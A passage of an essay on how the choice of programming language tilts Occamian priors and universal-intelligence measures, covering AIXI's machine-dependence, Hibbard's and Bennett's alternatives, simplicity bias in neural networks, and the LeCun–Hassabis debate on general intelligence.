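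titotal adds that Ockham's razor is unkind to Newton's explanation, because it requires an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in the picture. This would be a strong objection if the razor penalised large objects, but an Occamian prior penalises long descriptions. You can write 10<sup>25</sup> in a few characters, so the Earth's mass costs the theory perhaps a dozen bits. The spaceship is also an unfortunate example for titotal, because Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a small closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. A learner that took the spaceship seriously would be closer to Einstein than to Newton. It would still have no evidence that he was right.

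### Finding the camera

So far, the 400 bits have described a universe, but the learner receives only the output of one camera. To predict that output, a program needs the universe's laws, the camera's place and time, and the rules for turning the light there into pixels. The limit of K bits applies to all of this together.

Specifying where and when the three frames occur takes 317 bits, nearly as many as the laws in the example. Lloyd estimates the volume of the observable universe at about 10<sup>78</sup> cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre takes 259 bits. Picking out one second from 10<sup>10</sup> years takes another 58. If a billion places in the universe would produce the same frames, the program can specify any one of them, which saves 30 bits.

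These bits don't affect the comparison between Newton and Einstein, since both theories need them to specify where the camera is. But they count against both theories when the rival is a program that draws a red disc moving down a screen, because that program needs no planet or camera. titotal used this against Yudkowsky by illustrating the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealing that both were computer graphics. Neither program contained Newton's or Einstein's law of gravity. A reader replied that graphics programs that draw convincing apples are much more complicated than the laws of physics. That is probably true of programs that draw a detailed video, but a very crude program may be enough to explain three blurry frames.

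With more video, better predictions soon make up for the extra bits. If the full universe predicts each frame just one bit better than the red disc does, then at 30 frames per second it makes up the 317 bits in 11 seconds. One reader thought that the rules connecting the laws to the pixels might take a megabyte, which would take about three days to make up at the same rate. But before the two predictions could be compared, a computer would have to simulate the universe from the Big Bang to the camera, which by Lloyd's estimate takes about 10<sup>120</sup> operations.

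## How the choice of language tilts an Occamian prior

The previous section gave lengths, such as 400 bits for our universe and a 20-bit difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's, without naming the programming language they depend on. Barta's "untainted" Occamian prior doesn't specify a language either. A hypothesis's length depends on the language it is written in, so choosing a language favours some hypotheses over others. How much this matters depends on how much the lengths can change from one language to another.

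### The invariance theorem

The usual reassurance is a theorem that limits the change to a fixed number of bits. Take two reference machines, U and V, where a reference machine is the language or universal computer in which you measure description lengths. Each can run anything the other can if you give it a translator. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) sketches the proof:

1. Let q be a program that makes V imitate U.
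2. If p is the shortest program that prints x on U, then V prints x when you give it q followed by p.
3. So K<sub>V</sub>(x) is at most K<sub>U</sub>(x) plus the length of q.
4. A translator r in the other direction shows that K<sub>U</sub>(x) is at most K<sub>V</sub>(x) plus the length of r.

Together these give:

|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c

Here c is the length of the longer translator, and it is the same for every x. If c is 1,000 bits and x is a patternless record of a billion bits, the values of K(x) on the two machines differ by at most 0.0001%. Legg and Hutter conclude that K is nearly independent of the machine, and they expect c to be small for reasonable machines.

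But 1,000 bits is more than the whole description of a 400-bit universe. Suppose that Newton's laws take 200 bits on an ordinary machine U, and general relativity takes 220. A second machine, N, follows two rules. If the program is the single bit 1, N generates a world that obeys Newton's laws. If the program starts with 0, N drops the 0 and runs the rest as U would. N can compute everything that U can, so it is a legitimate reference machine. But Newton's laws take 1 bit on N, and general relativity takes 221.

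A learner that uses U starts with odds of 2<sup>20</sup> to 1 for Newton, so slightly more than 20 bits of evidence against Newton will make it favor the other theory. A learner that uses N starts with odds of 2<sup>220</sup> to 1. When the evidence is between 20 and 220 bits, the two learners favor different theories, even though they have the same data and the same preference for short programs. The theorem still holds. Running U's programs on N takes one extra bit, and running N's programs on U takes about 200, because the translator has to contain Newton's laws.

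You could equally build a machine on which general relativity is a one-bit program. A learner that measured simplicity by program length on that machine would favour general relativity before it saw the first webcam frame of the falling apple.

N's designer has raised the weight of Newton's laws from 2<sup>−200</sup> to 2<sup>−1</sup>, which amounts to 199 bits of prior knowledge. The designer of a tilted prior does the same thing. The definition of a universal prior doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prior either. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call a prior universal if it gives every environment in a very broad computable class some weight above zero. Mixing such a prior with any one of those environments, in any proportion short of 100%, gives another universal prior, so a prior can put 99.9% of its weight on our universe and still be universal.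 Lattimore and Hutter called the preference for short programs a universal bias, but N's prior is just as universal and heavily favours Newtonian problems.

So no Occamian prior is neutral, and we can only judge how tilted one is relative to a machine that somebody has chosen. For a learner that only predicts, the choice of machine has a limited effect, because it changes the bound of K bits on total loss by at most c. The effect can still be large. If the shortest program on a machine is longer than a million bits, the bound doesn't rule out a million mistakes.

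### A measure of intelligence that contains a prior

The same choice affects attempts to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, the agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, with total rewards that never exceed 1. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, its universal intelligence is:

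Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weight 2<sup>−K</sup> to reward agents for using Occam's razor, as intelligence tests do. If test-takers are asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter take 10 to be the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler. On a machine with that polynomial as a one-bit instruction, the polynomial would be the simpler rule, so the intelligent answer would be 58.

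Legg and Hutter introduce the weights as a prior that assigns a probability to each environment. An agent scores well if it does well in the environments to which the prior gives high probability. Suppose environment A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5. One agent earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, which contributes 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or 0.116, to its score. Another earns 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, which contributes 0.041. These contributions would be reversed on a machine where A takes 5 bits and B takes 3.

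Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple, and they suggest limiting the reference machine's complexity. But they also claim that their measure depends on no subjective criteria, which is hard to reconcile with this admission.

They also deliberately left computation out of their measure, so they would have rejected Barta's wish to normalise for elementary operations. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They considered efficiency an important goal for AI research but not part of what "intelligence" means. Unlike Chollet's measure, theirs doesn't penalise prior knowledge, so an agent that starts out expecting the heavily weighted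 environments scores higher as a result.

### Bad machines for an ideal agent

AIXI, an ideal agent defined by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It uses a universal prior to predict the results of every course of action, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Its top score is expected, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. But AIXI also needs a reference machine, and Leike and Hutter proved that some choices of machine make it perform very badly.

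One of their machines makes AIXI indifferent to what it does. In the simplest case, the agent makes one choice, up or down. Every program starts with an extra bit. If the bit is 0, the rest of the program runs as usual, and if it is 1, the program runs with "up" and "down" exchanged. Both versions have the same length and so the same weight. For every world in which going up earns a reward, there's an equally probable one in which going down earns the same reward, so AIXI expects the same reward from both choices. For an agent that makes m two-way choices, m extra bits have the same effect, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

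Leike and Hutter's other construction, the dogmatic prior, is more troubling. It starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε. It then adds an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates, which they call going to hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary prior by ε/2.

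With ε = 0.01, the threatening environment has 99% of the total weight. If AIXI departs from the policy, it can expect at most 1% of the maximum reward, so it obeys as long as it expects obedience to earn more than that. Experience gained while obeying can't change the relative weights of the two components, because they make identical predictions until AIXI disobeys and the likelihood ratio stays at 1.

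Suppose the task is to predict a sequence, with a reward for each correct bit, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with this prior keeps following the policy and does worse than random guessing. If it maximizes only the next reward, it abandons the policy, because the prospect of permanent punishment no longer affects its choice.

Three results about Υ follow:

- For any version of the measure, some machine gives an AIXI that scores as close as you like to the minimum.
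- For any AIXI, some version of the measure gives it a score close to zero while other agents score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some version of the measure gives it a score close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever machine is used. This means that no agent can beat it in one environment without losing to it in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that this guarantees little on Earth, where agents that start with knowledge of our environment do better. You wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, for example. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the property guarantees nothing. For any two policies that ever act differently, some environment rewards the choice of one and punishes the choice of the other.

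They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. This was a substantial concession, since Hutter invented AIXI and co-wrote the 2007 paper. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the result and notes that researchers had once conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in any computable environment.

AIXI with a bad prior still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it fails because it never tries the others. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent that explores deliberately, and its average performance approaches the best available for any choice of universal machine. But exploring requires it to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, after which the best available performance is poor and easy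 to achieve.

A bad language therefore causes a predictor to make a limited number of extra mistakes, but it can mislead an agent permanently. This strengthens Barta's case for choosing the prior with our universe in mind, although a designer who does so can also build in a dogma.

### Hibbard's finite measure

Hibbard found the problem with the measure seven years before Leike and Hutter. He built a machine like N, on which the program "1" generates any environment you choose, and made all the other programs much longer. Putting 20 extra zeros in front of those programs gives the other environments a total weight of less than one in a million. An agent's score is then half its performance in the chosen environment, to within a millionth. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, again argued that the measure is unbiased only if the machine is constrained.

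He also questioned whether short programs deserve more weight in a test. When a learner looks for an explanation of its data, the programs are possible explanations, and Occam's razor prefers short ones. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the programs are environments that test the agent, and longer programs make harder tests, which arguably should count for more. But because there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, the weights have to approach zero as complexity increases.

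Hibbard avoided this by making the set of environments finite. Each environment is a machine whose number of internal states is between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The maximum allows complex environments to have as much weight as simple ones, or more.

Hibbard then gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, and found that every agent gets the same score if the environments never return to an earlier state. For each such environment, there are others that differ only in the reward attached to one state. An agent visits that state at most once, so it can't learn which reward to expect. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 1/2. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorems. Hibbard argued that our universe meets the condition because, by the second law of thermodynamics, it never repeats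 a state.

Hibbard's fix was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical variables, fixed memory, and limits on program length. Short programs of this kind tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, so an agent can learn from experience. Hibbard acknowledged that the numerical operations skew the test towards worlds that resemble ours. His prior is still tilted, but he describes the tilt, which Legg and Hutter did not do for theirs.

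### Looking for a natural machine

Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine that everybody should use instead of absurd ones, without relying on anyone's taste. As Leike and Hutter describe his attempt, he imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with shorter translators making a move more likely. Stable long-run probabilities would show which machines are easiest for the others to imitate, but this process has none.

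You could instead require short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that somebody would then have to choose the standard. The rule also wouldn't exclude all the bad machines. It would exclude the one that causes indifference, at least for an agent with a long life, because running ordinary programs on that machine takes one extra bit for every choice. But running them on the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 takes only 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, ε, and the policy, so it can also be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

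*Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) considers basing simplicity on physics, so that the simplest hypothesis is the one that takes the least energy to compute. This would settle the choice of language, but it would tilt the prior towards our universe from the start because it relies on our universe's physics. Everyday programming languages have a milder form of the same problem, because people designed them for tasks they cared about.

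*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor imprecise and asks what "simplicity" means. The criticism is unfair to their formula, which is exact once you name a machine, but the question is reasonable when applied to how to choose that machine.

### Accepting the choice

Another reply is that a prior has to come from somewhere, and the language is as good a place as any to put it. Sunehag and Hutter take this approach when they advise looking for a machine on which our environment has a short description. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) mentions that scientists can defend the razor by its past success. If they do, they should also credit the mathematical language in which they judged theories to be simple, since they had spent centuries adapting it to the world.

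Neural networks, for example, tend to fit their training data with simple functions. A common component called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is important to this tendency. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) argues that simplicity is a good prior on average but not the best for every task. It adjusts the bias by learning a component to replace ReLU on each dataset, which in effect lets the data help choose the language.

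A score that depends on the choice of machine still means something if its author names the machine, just as a speed means something if you know what it is relative to. But anyone who says that one agent is more intelligent than another has to name the machine too, unless the first agent scores at least as high in every environment.

### Preferring the weakest hypothesis

The remaining reply is to stop favoring simpler hypotheses. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a gap in the case for favoring them, at least for neural networks. Classical theory proves a link between good predictions and the simplicity of a whole class of models. Recent explanations of why networks predict well rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model a network learns, and they have no such proof.

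In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Michael Timothy Bennett traces AIXI's dependence on the choice of machine to the interpreter between the agent's program and the world. He instead treats the agent as part of the world. He also thinks simplicity is the wrong property to favor, so he replaces description length with what he calls weakness.

A hypothesis in his system is a set of statements chosen from a finite vocabulary. Its weakness is the number of ways to add to it without contradiction, so a weaker hypothesis rules out less. A learner should choose the weakest hypothesis that gives exactly the right answers in the cases it has seen. This is different from choosing the shortest, because a short statement such as "all things are blue crabs" can rule out almost everything, while a long one can rule out almost nothing.

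Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, tested the idea on binary arithmetic. There were 16 problems for each operation, which he wrote as strings of four input bits and four output bits. He deleted the same bit from a copy of every string, and the task was to restore it. A program saw some of the complete strings and found both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A hypothesis passed only if it restored all 16 strings and allowed no wrong ones. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples:

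| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis passed | Shortest hypothesis passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis passed between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The fivefold figure is the least reliable, because 1% of at most 256 trials is no more than three successes. The results with 14 examples are much stronger evidence. The gap is smaller if partial success counts. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypotheses recovered 98% of the strings on average and the shortest 91%. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) describes the results as an improvement of 110 to 500%, but 1.1 to 5 times the rate is an improvement of 10 to 400%.

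The experiment covers two operations on very small numbers and measures length by the size of a logical formula, not by the shortest program. It shows that weakness can beat one kind of simplicity on arithmetic. Bennett makes the much broader claim that weakness is the best possible guide if all tasks are equally likely.

His proof doesn't support this. By his definition, a hypothesis generalises to a task only if it permits the correct answers and no others. But the proof counts a hypothesis that permits w answers as generalising to 2<sup>w</sup> tasks, one for each set of correct answers that could be drawn from them. By that count, the empty hypothesis, which rules out nothing, generalises to every task, even though it also permits every wrong answer. Under the definition, once the questions are fixed, each hypothesis is right for exactly one set of answers. So if all tasks are equally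 likely, every hypothesis that fits the data has the same chance of being right, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest.

Bennett better explains why short theories so often work. If a vocabulary had a word for every possible fact, you could state any hypothesis in one word, and all hypotheses would be equally simple. Real vocabularies are finite, so some hypotheses need more words. He argues that engineers and natural selection favour vocabularies in which versatile hypotheses are short, and that this makes simplicity appear to cause success. If he is right, our languages already contain information about the world, which partly answers Kelly's question about how simplicity could be a sign of truth.

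But weakness also depends on the vocabulary. If a vocabulary has words for two kinds of warm day but none for kinds of cold day, "tomorrow will be warm" is weaker than "tomorrow will be cold", because there are more ways to add detail to it. If we add words for frost, sleet and snow, the forecast of cold becomes the weaker one, although the weather hasn't changed.

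## Whether a tilted prior makes a learner less general

If every programming language favours some hypotheses, a designer can't avoid tilting a learner's prior and can only choose which way. Barta wanted to tilt it towards our universe, and SforSingularity agreed that this would make the machine's job easier. Barta presented the tilt as an alternative to truly general intelligence, which suggests that it makes a learner less general.

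Whether that is true depends on what "general" means. You might call a learner general for any of these reasons:

- It succeeds in every possible universe.
- It eventually succeeds in any computable universe, meaning any universe that a program can generate.
- It can learn new domains within our universe, as someone who has learned to cook can go on to learn to sail.

A tilt can't take away success in every universe, because the no-free-lunch theorems leave no learner with that ability to lose.

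An ideal predictor with a universal prior eventually succeeds in any computable universe, because its total loss there is bounded. This remains true if the prior is tilted to make unfamiliar universes less probable, as long as none becomes impossible. No real computer can succeed in every computable universe, with or without a tilted prior, because for each computer there is a computable universe that always does the opposite of what the computer predicts.

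The ability to learn new domains is closest to what Yudkowsky meant by "cross-domain", and a tilted prior can either help or harm it. Cooking and sailing take place in the same universe, so what you know about heat, water and ropes is useful in both. But a learner may carry over knowledge that doesn't apply, a difficulty Barta raised for his own proposal.

### Improbable and impossible hypotheses

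If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule leaves it at zero whatever the data are, so a learner can never come to believe a hypothesis that its designers excluded.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the designers allowed only for fair coins and coins that land heads 60% of the time. The learner will settle on 60%, because it is the closer of the two. On each toss it then loses more than a learner that knows the true rate, by an average of:

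0.7 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.7 ÷ 0.6) + 0.3 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.3 ÷ 0.4) = 0.031 bits

The extra loss is 31 bits after 1,000 tosses and 31,000 after a million, and it never stops growing. If the designers had given the true rate a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the extra loss would have been at most 20 bits in total. With the true rate excluded, the loss passes 20 bits after about 640 tosses.

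In the talk slides *How do we build a general intelligence?*, Wilson (2024) makes the same distinction between a learner's support, the set of solutions possible at the start, and its inductive biases, which make some solutions more likely than others. One of his examples is a graph of airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1961, which you could fit with a straight line, a cubic curve or a polynomial with 10,001 coefficients. A straight line can't follow a curve, however much data you collect. Wilson recommends combining a flexible set of hypotheses with a strong preference for simple ones. In this example, that would mean allowing the huge polynomial but expecting nearly all its coefficients to be close to zero.

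### A tilt with insurance

You can apply the same advice to a learner's whole prior. Let M be the universal prior and T a prior tilted strongly towards our universe. Give T nearly all the weight and M the rest:

P(x) = (1023/1024) × T(x) + (1/1024) × M(x)

P(x) can't be smaller than M(x)/1024. Taking logarithms, and remembering that 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>, gives:

total loss of P ≤ total loss of M + 10 bits

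The mixture therefore loses at most 10 bits more than the universal prior, however wrong the tilt is. In the deterministic 400-bit universe of the earlier examples, its total loss is at most 410 bits. If the tilt is right, the mixture loses at most log<sub>2</sub>(1024/1023), or about 0.0014, bits more than T alone.

Observations shift weight between the two parts. Suppose T can't predict a new kind of sequence and gives each bit a probability of 1/2, while M gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9. The odds start at 1,023 to 1 in favour of T. Each observation multiplies the odds for M by 1.8, so after twelve observations they favour M.

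So an ideal predictor with a tilted prior can still eventually succeed in any computable universe. The tilt also can't save it much more data than it takes to write the tilt down. If a program of k bits computes T, then M already gives T a weight of about 2<sup>−k</sup>, so the universal prior loses at most about k bits compared with T.

These guarantees don't extend to a learner that acts. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is a mixture that puts about 1% of its weight on an ordinary universal prior. A predictor using this mixture loses at most about 7 extra bits, but an agent using it may never collect the data that would show the threatened punishment isn't real.

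### When the tilt is wrong

The 10-bit limit also assumes that the learner can use M, which no computer can calculate. A real learner has to search for programs, and the mixture doesn't shorten that search.

Suppose a computer divides its time in the same proportions, spending 1,023 of every 1,024 steps on the hypotheses that the tilt favours and one step on a blind search. If the tilt correctly supplies 360 of the 400 bits, the computer checks the remaining 2<sup>40</sup> programs in 18 minutes, as before, plus about a second for the blind search. If the tilt is wrong, the blind search must check 2<sup>400</sup> programs at 1/1,024 of its normal speed. The wrong tilt sets the learner back by only 10 bits of data, but the computer would never finish the search.

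But a learner with no tilt would have had to search the same 2<sup>400</sup> programs and would also have failed. The wrong tilt slowed the search by a factor of 1,024, which makes no practical difference when nobody could finish the search anyway. The slowdown matters more when a blind search is feasible, because a search that would have taken an hour takes six weeks. Designers who think a blind search might work should therefore give it more than a thousandth of the search time.

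A more realistic problem is a tilt that is only partly wrong, and how much it hurts the learner depends on the form of the knowledge. Suppose the designers supply all 400 bits as ten pieces of 40 bits, and one piece is wrong. A learner that can only accept or reject the whole package has to go back to searching 2<sup>400</sup> programs. A learner that can replace one piece at a time has to test at most 2<sup>40</sup> replacements for each of the ten pieces, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> candidates. At a billion per second, it would finish in about three hours, even if the pieces are useless until all ten are right.

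### Knowing when knowledge applies

Barta doubted that a machine could revise knowledge in this way if people had given it the conclusions. If it started with a high prior on the Cornell pendulum equations and then encountered people, it might be unable to determine when the equations apply, where to find the evidence for them, or how to keep them out of its theory of social psychology. Each difficulty has a different answer.

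A Bayesian learner can find out when the equations apply if it can express the conditions. The energy equation for the double pendulum describes a device with two rigid arms and little friction. Suppose the designers give a version without those conditions 1,000 times the prior probability of the version with them. Observations of people count against the unconditional version, and about ten bits of evidence make the two equally probable. But if the learner's language can't express the conditions, the correct version has a probability of zero, and the learner must either keep the unconditional version, which is false, or discard the equation even though it is useful for the pendulum.

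The learner could also discard too much. Energy is conserved in a walking person, but the four variables of the double pendulum don't account for all of it. A physicist who saw the equation fail would look for the missing energy in food, muscles and heat. A learner given only the equation would have no reason to suspect that it is a special case of a wider law.

Finding the supporting evidence is harder, because a prior probability contains no record of where it came from. Suppose the designers give an equation 20 bits of support on the basis of Schmidt and Lipson's 1,520 samples. If the learner later counts the same samples as new evidence, the equation ends up with 40 bits. If someone then discovers that the cameras were faulty, the learner can remove the 20 bits it added, but it has no record that the first 20 depended on the same cameras.

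Designers could avoid this by giving the learner the experimental records instead of the conclusion. The learner updates its old prior on the records using Bayes' rule, and the result serves as a tilted prior for everything that follows. It has the same head start and can trace each belief to the data behind it. However, it has to do the computation that the tilt was supposed to save. Training a language model on textbooks and scientific papers is a rough version of this, since the text contains the conditions and reasons along with the equations, although the model keeps no explicit list of which passages support which beliefs.

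Barta's worry about social psychology applies only to some kinds of tilt. If the laws of pendulums and the laws of social behaviour are independent under the prior, raising the probability of a pendulum equation doesn't change the probability of any theory of social behaviour. A general preference, however, can cause errors in other fields. Suppose the designers notice that conserved quantities are common in physics and give every hypothesis that contains one an extra ten bits. The learner will then prefer such theories in psychology too, where they may be rare. If a typical psychology experiment favours the better theory by 4 to 1, it supplies two bits of evidence, so offsetting the bias takes five experiments. Physicists can collect ten bits from a moment of video, so the same bias would hardly matter in physics.

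SforSingularity replied that psychology has statistical laws too. That supports a mild preference for regularity in every domain, but not a preference for the particular regularities of mechanics.

Good predictions don't show that a learner has learned a law it can apply in a new domain. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravitation.

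### Simplicity preferences in neural networks

The evidence from neural networks mostly concerns one kind of bias, a preference for simple functions. If real problems in different domains have simple structure, the same bias should help with all of them.

Wilson argued for this in his talk, which summarised a 2023 paper on inductive biases that he had written with Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and Keefer Rowan. People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to build a specialised learner for each task. Goldblum and colleagues contend that real data have short descriptions, so one prior that favours short descriptions can be enough for a wide variety of tasks. Their argument uses a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

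error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

Here K is the length in bits of the rule the learner found, in a suitable code, and n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, a rule of 1,000 bits can do at most 8.3 percentage points worse on new cases than on the training cases. The limit is 26 points for a rule of 10,000 bits and 83 points for one of 100,000 bits, which is too loose to be useful. The formula doesn't depend on how many rules the learner could have considered, so a very large set of hypotheses does no harm if the learner ends up with a short rule.

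Wilson reported three findings that bear on generality:

- Convolutional networks provably generalise well to tables of data, although engineers designed them for images.
- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gives simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and larger models compress more.
- GPT models prefer simple sequences even when their parameters are random, before any training.

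The result for tables is the most relevant, because a convolutional network has a strong tilt towards images. It applies the same small filter at every position, which suits a photograph but not a table of ages and incomes. The bound shows that the network learned something reliable despite this tilt. It doesn't rule out that a learner designed for tables would do better.

The result for random parameters shows that part of the preference for simplicity comes from the network's design rather than from human text. But researchers chose that design after decades of trying others on real data, and, as with any Occamian prior, the design determines what counts as simple. Networks that work well across domains therefore aren't evidence for Barta's untainted prior, because people may already have adapted the networks' measure of simplicity to our world.

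In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues tested how strong the bias toward simple functions has to be. They used networks that assign one of two labels to each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, combinations, and so 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The number of possible descriptions doubles with each additional bit, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. To keep the complex functions from outweighing the simple ones, the probability of each function has to fall by about half per bit. Mingard and colleagues found a bias of about this strength in ordinary networks. When they weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range, the networks became worse at learning simple functions.

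A bias toward simple functions helps a learner only when the target function has a simple description. This is a reason to adjust the bias to each dataset, as *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* does.

Wilson also gave an example of a learned tilt that carries over to a new domain. Language models trained on text can forecast a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, without further training. He attributed this to the models' flexibility combined with a strong simplicity bias, though their training text also contained many numbers.

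He concluded that universal learning should be possible in the real world. Yet his last slide put the discovery of scientific theories more than 100 years away and asked how anyone could develop an algorithm to propose something like general relativity. He evidently didn't think a preference for simplicity would be enough. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6 recovered new terms in altered laws, so a century now looks too long. But altering a published formula leaves most of the theory in place.

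### Why people have strong biases

People are the usual example of general intelligence, and they start with strong biases. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains these biases as a response to three limits: people have little time to learn, each has one brain with a fixed amount of computation, and they cannot copy the contents of one brain into another.

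A person's limited time also limits their data, so they learn everything from much less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that speaking that many words at 150 per minute would take over 5,000 years. Because people can't buy more data, as developers often can, they can learn faster only by starting with a better inductive bias.

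This is compatible with the earlier calculation that 360 bits of prior knowledge save only 15 pixels of data. That calculation concerns total loss over a lifetime, and a low total doesn't help someone who makes a fatal mistake on the first day. As Griffiths points out, people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't have survived. Real brains also need much more data than the ideal learner in that calculation to learn the same thing.

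Limited computation affects how people solve problems. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every position of the Rubik's cube, but the solutions fill a huge table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and rely on subgoals, such as finishing one side first. Griffiths argues that subgoals aren't a necessary part of intelligence, because a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end.

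He traces teaching, language and writing to the third limit. Machines can directly copy what other machines have learned, so one machine can benefit from the experience of thousands.

On this view, the human tilt suits human limits, and an AI with different limits might do better with a different tilt. The value of Barta's tilt therefore depends on what the learner is short of. Griffiths notes that collecting more data has often worked better for AI than engineering good biases, but that data remain scarce in fields such as particle physics and cosmology. Machines also have limited computation, and no computer could search through 2<sup>400</sup> programs, however much data it had.

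He suggests thinking of evolution as a kind of training on a larger set of data, which took place before any individual was born. If so, the tilt in the human prior came from our universe, and no designer had to choose it.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two AI researchers argued in public about whether people are general at all. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks that the term really means human-level intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He argues that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice what they can't do. In a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, he made the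 point almost tautologically, saying that the problems we can imagine are the problems we can imagine.

He gave the example of chess, which he said computers play far better than people because people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, but argued that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also used the chess example to support human generality, saying it was amazing that people had invented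 chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis's argument from Turing machines is weaker than his examples. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily learn any program from data. A laptop programmed to guess "yes" to every question is as close to a Turing machine as any other laptop, but it learns nothing. Extra time and memory can't guarantee success in every computable universe either, because a universe with the same time and memory can run a copy of the learner and do the opposite of what it predicts. The claim is more plausible if it means that a person with enough paper could carry out any procedure that someone explained to them.

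The invention of chess and aeroplanes is much better evidence, but for a different kind of generality. It shows that brains strongly tilted towards one way of life could learn domains that didn't exist when the tilt evolved. LeCun's chess example doesn't contradict this, because people did learn chess, even though machines later learned to play it better.

LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence and argue that people have neither. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they write, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

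The share of possible functions that people can learn is certainly tiny. LeCun has elsewhere considered a visual signal of a million bits. Such a signal can take 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> values, or about 10<sup>301,030</sup>, so defining one yes-or-no function by listing its answer for every value takes about 10<sup>301,030</sup> bits. Lloyd estimated that the whole universe can hold about 10<sup>90</sup> bits. No physical system could store more than a tiny share of these functions, so the argument can't show that people are more specialised than anything else could be. Nearly all of the functions also have no pattern, and nobody would have a reason to learn them.

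Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument about abilities that other systems do have. Many animals can find their way by echoes, and an ordinary computer can play chess much better than Magnus Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore consider Carlsen good at chess only by human standards. This is a fair objection to using people as the measure of generality, though playing chess worse than a computer doesn't mean a person can't learn it.

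### Specialised and adaptable

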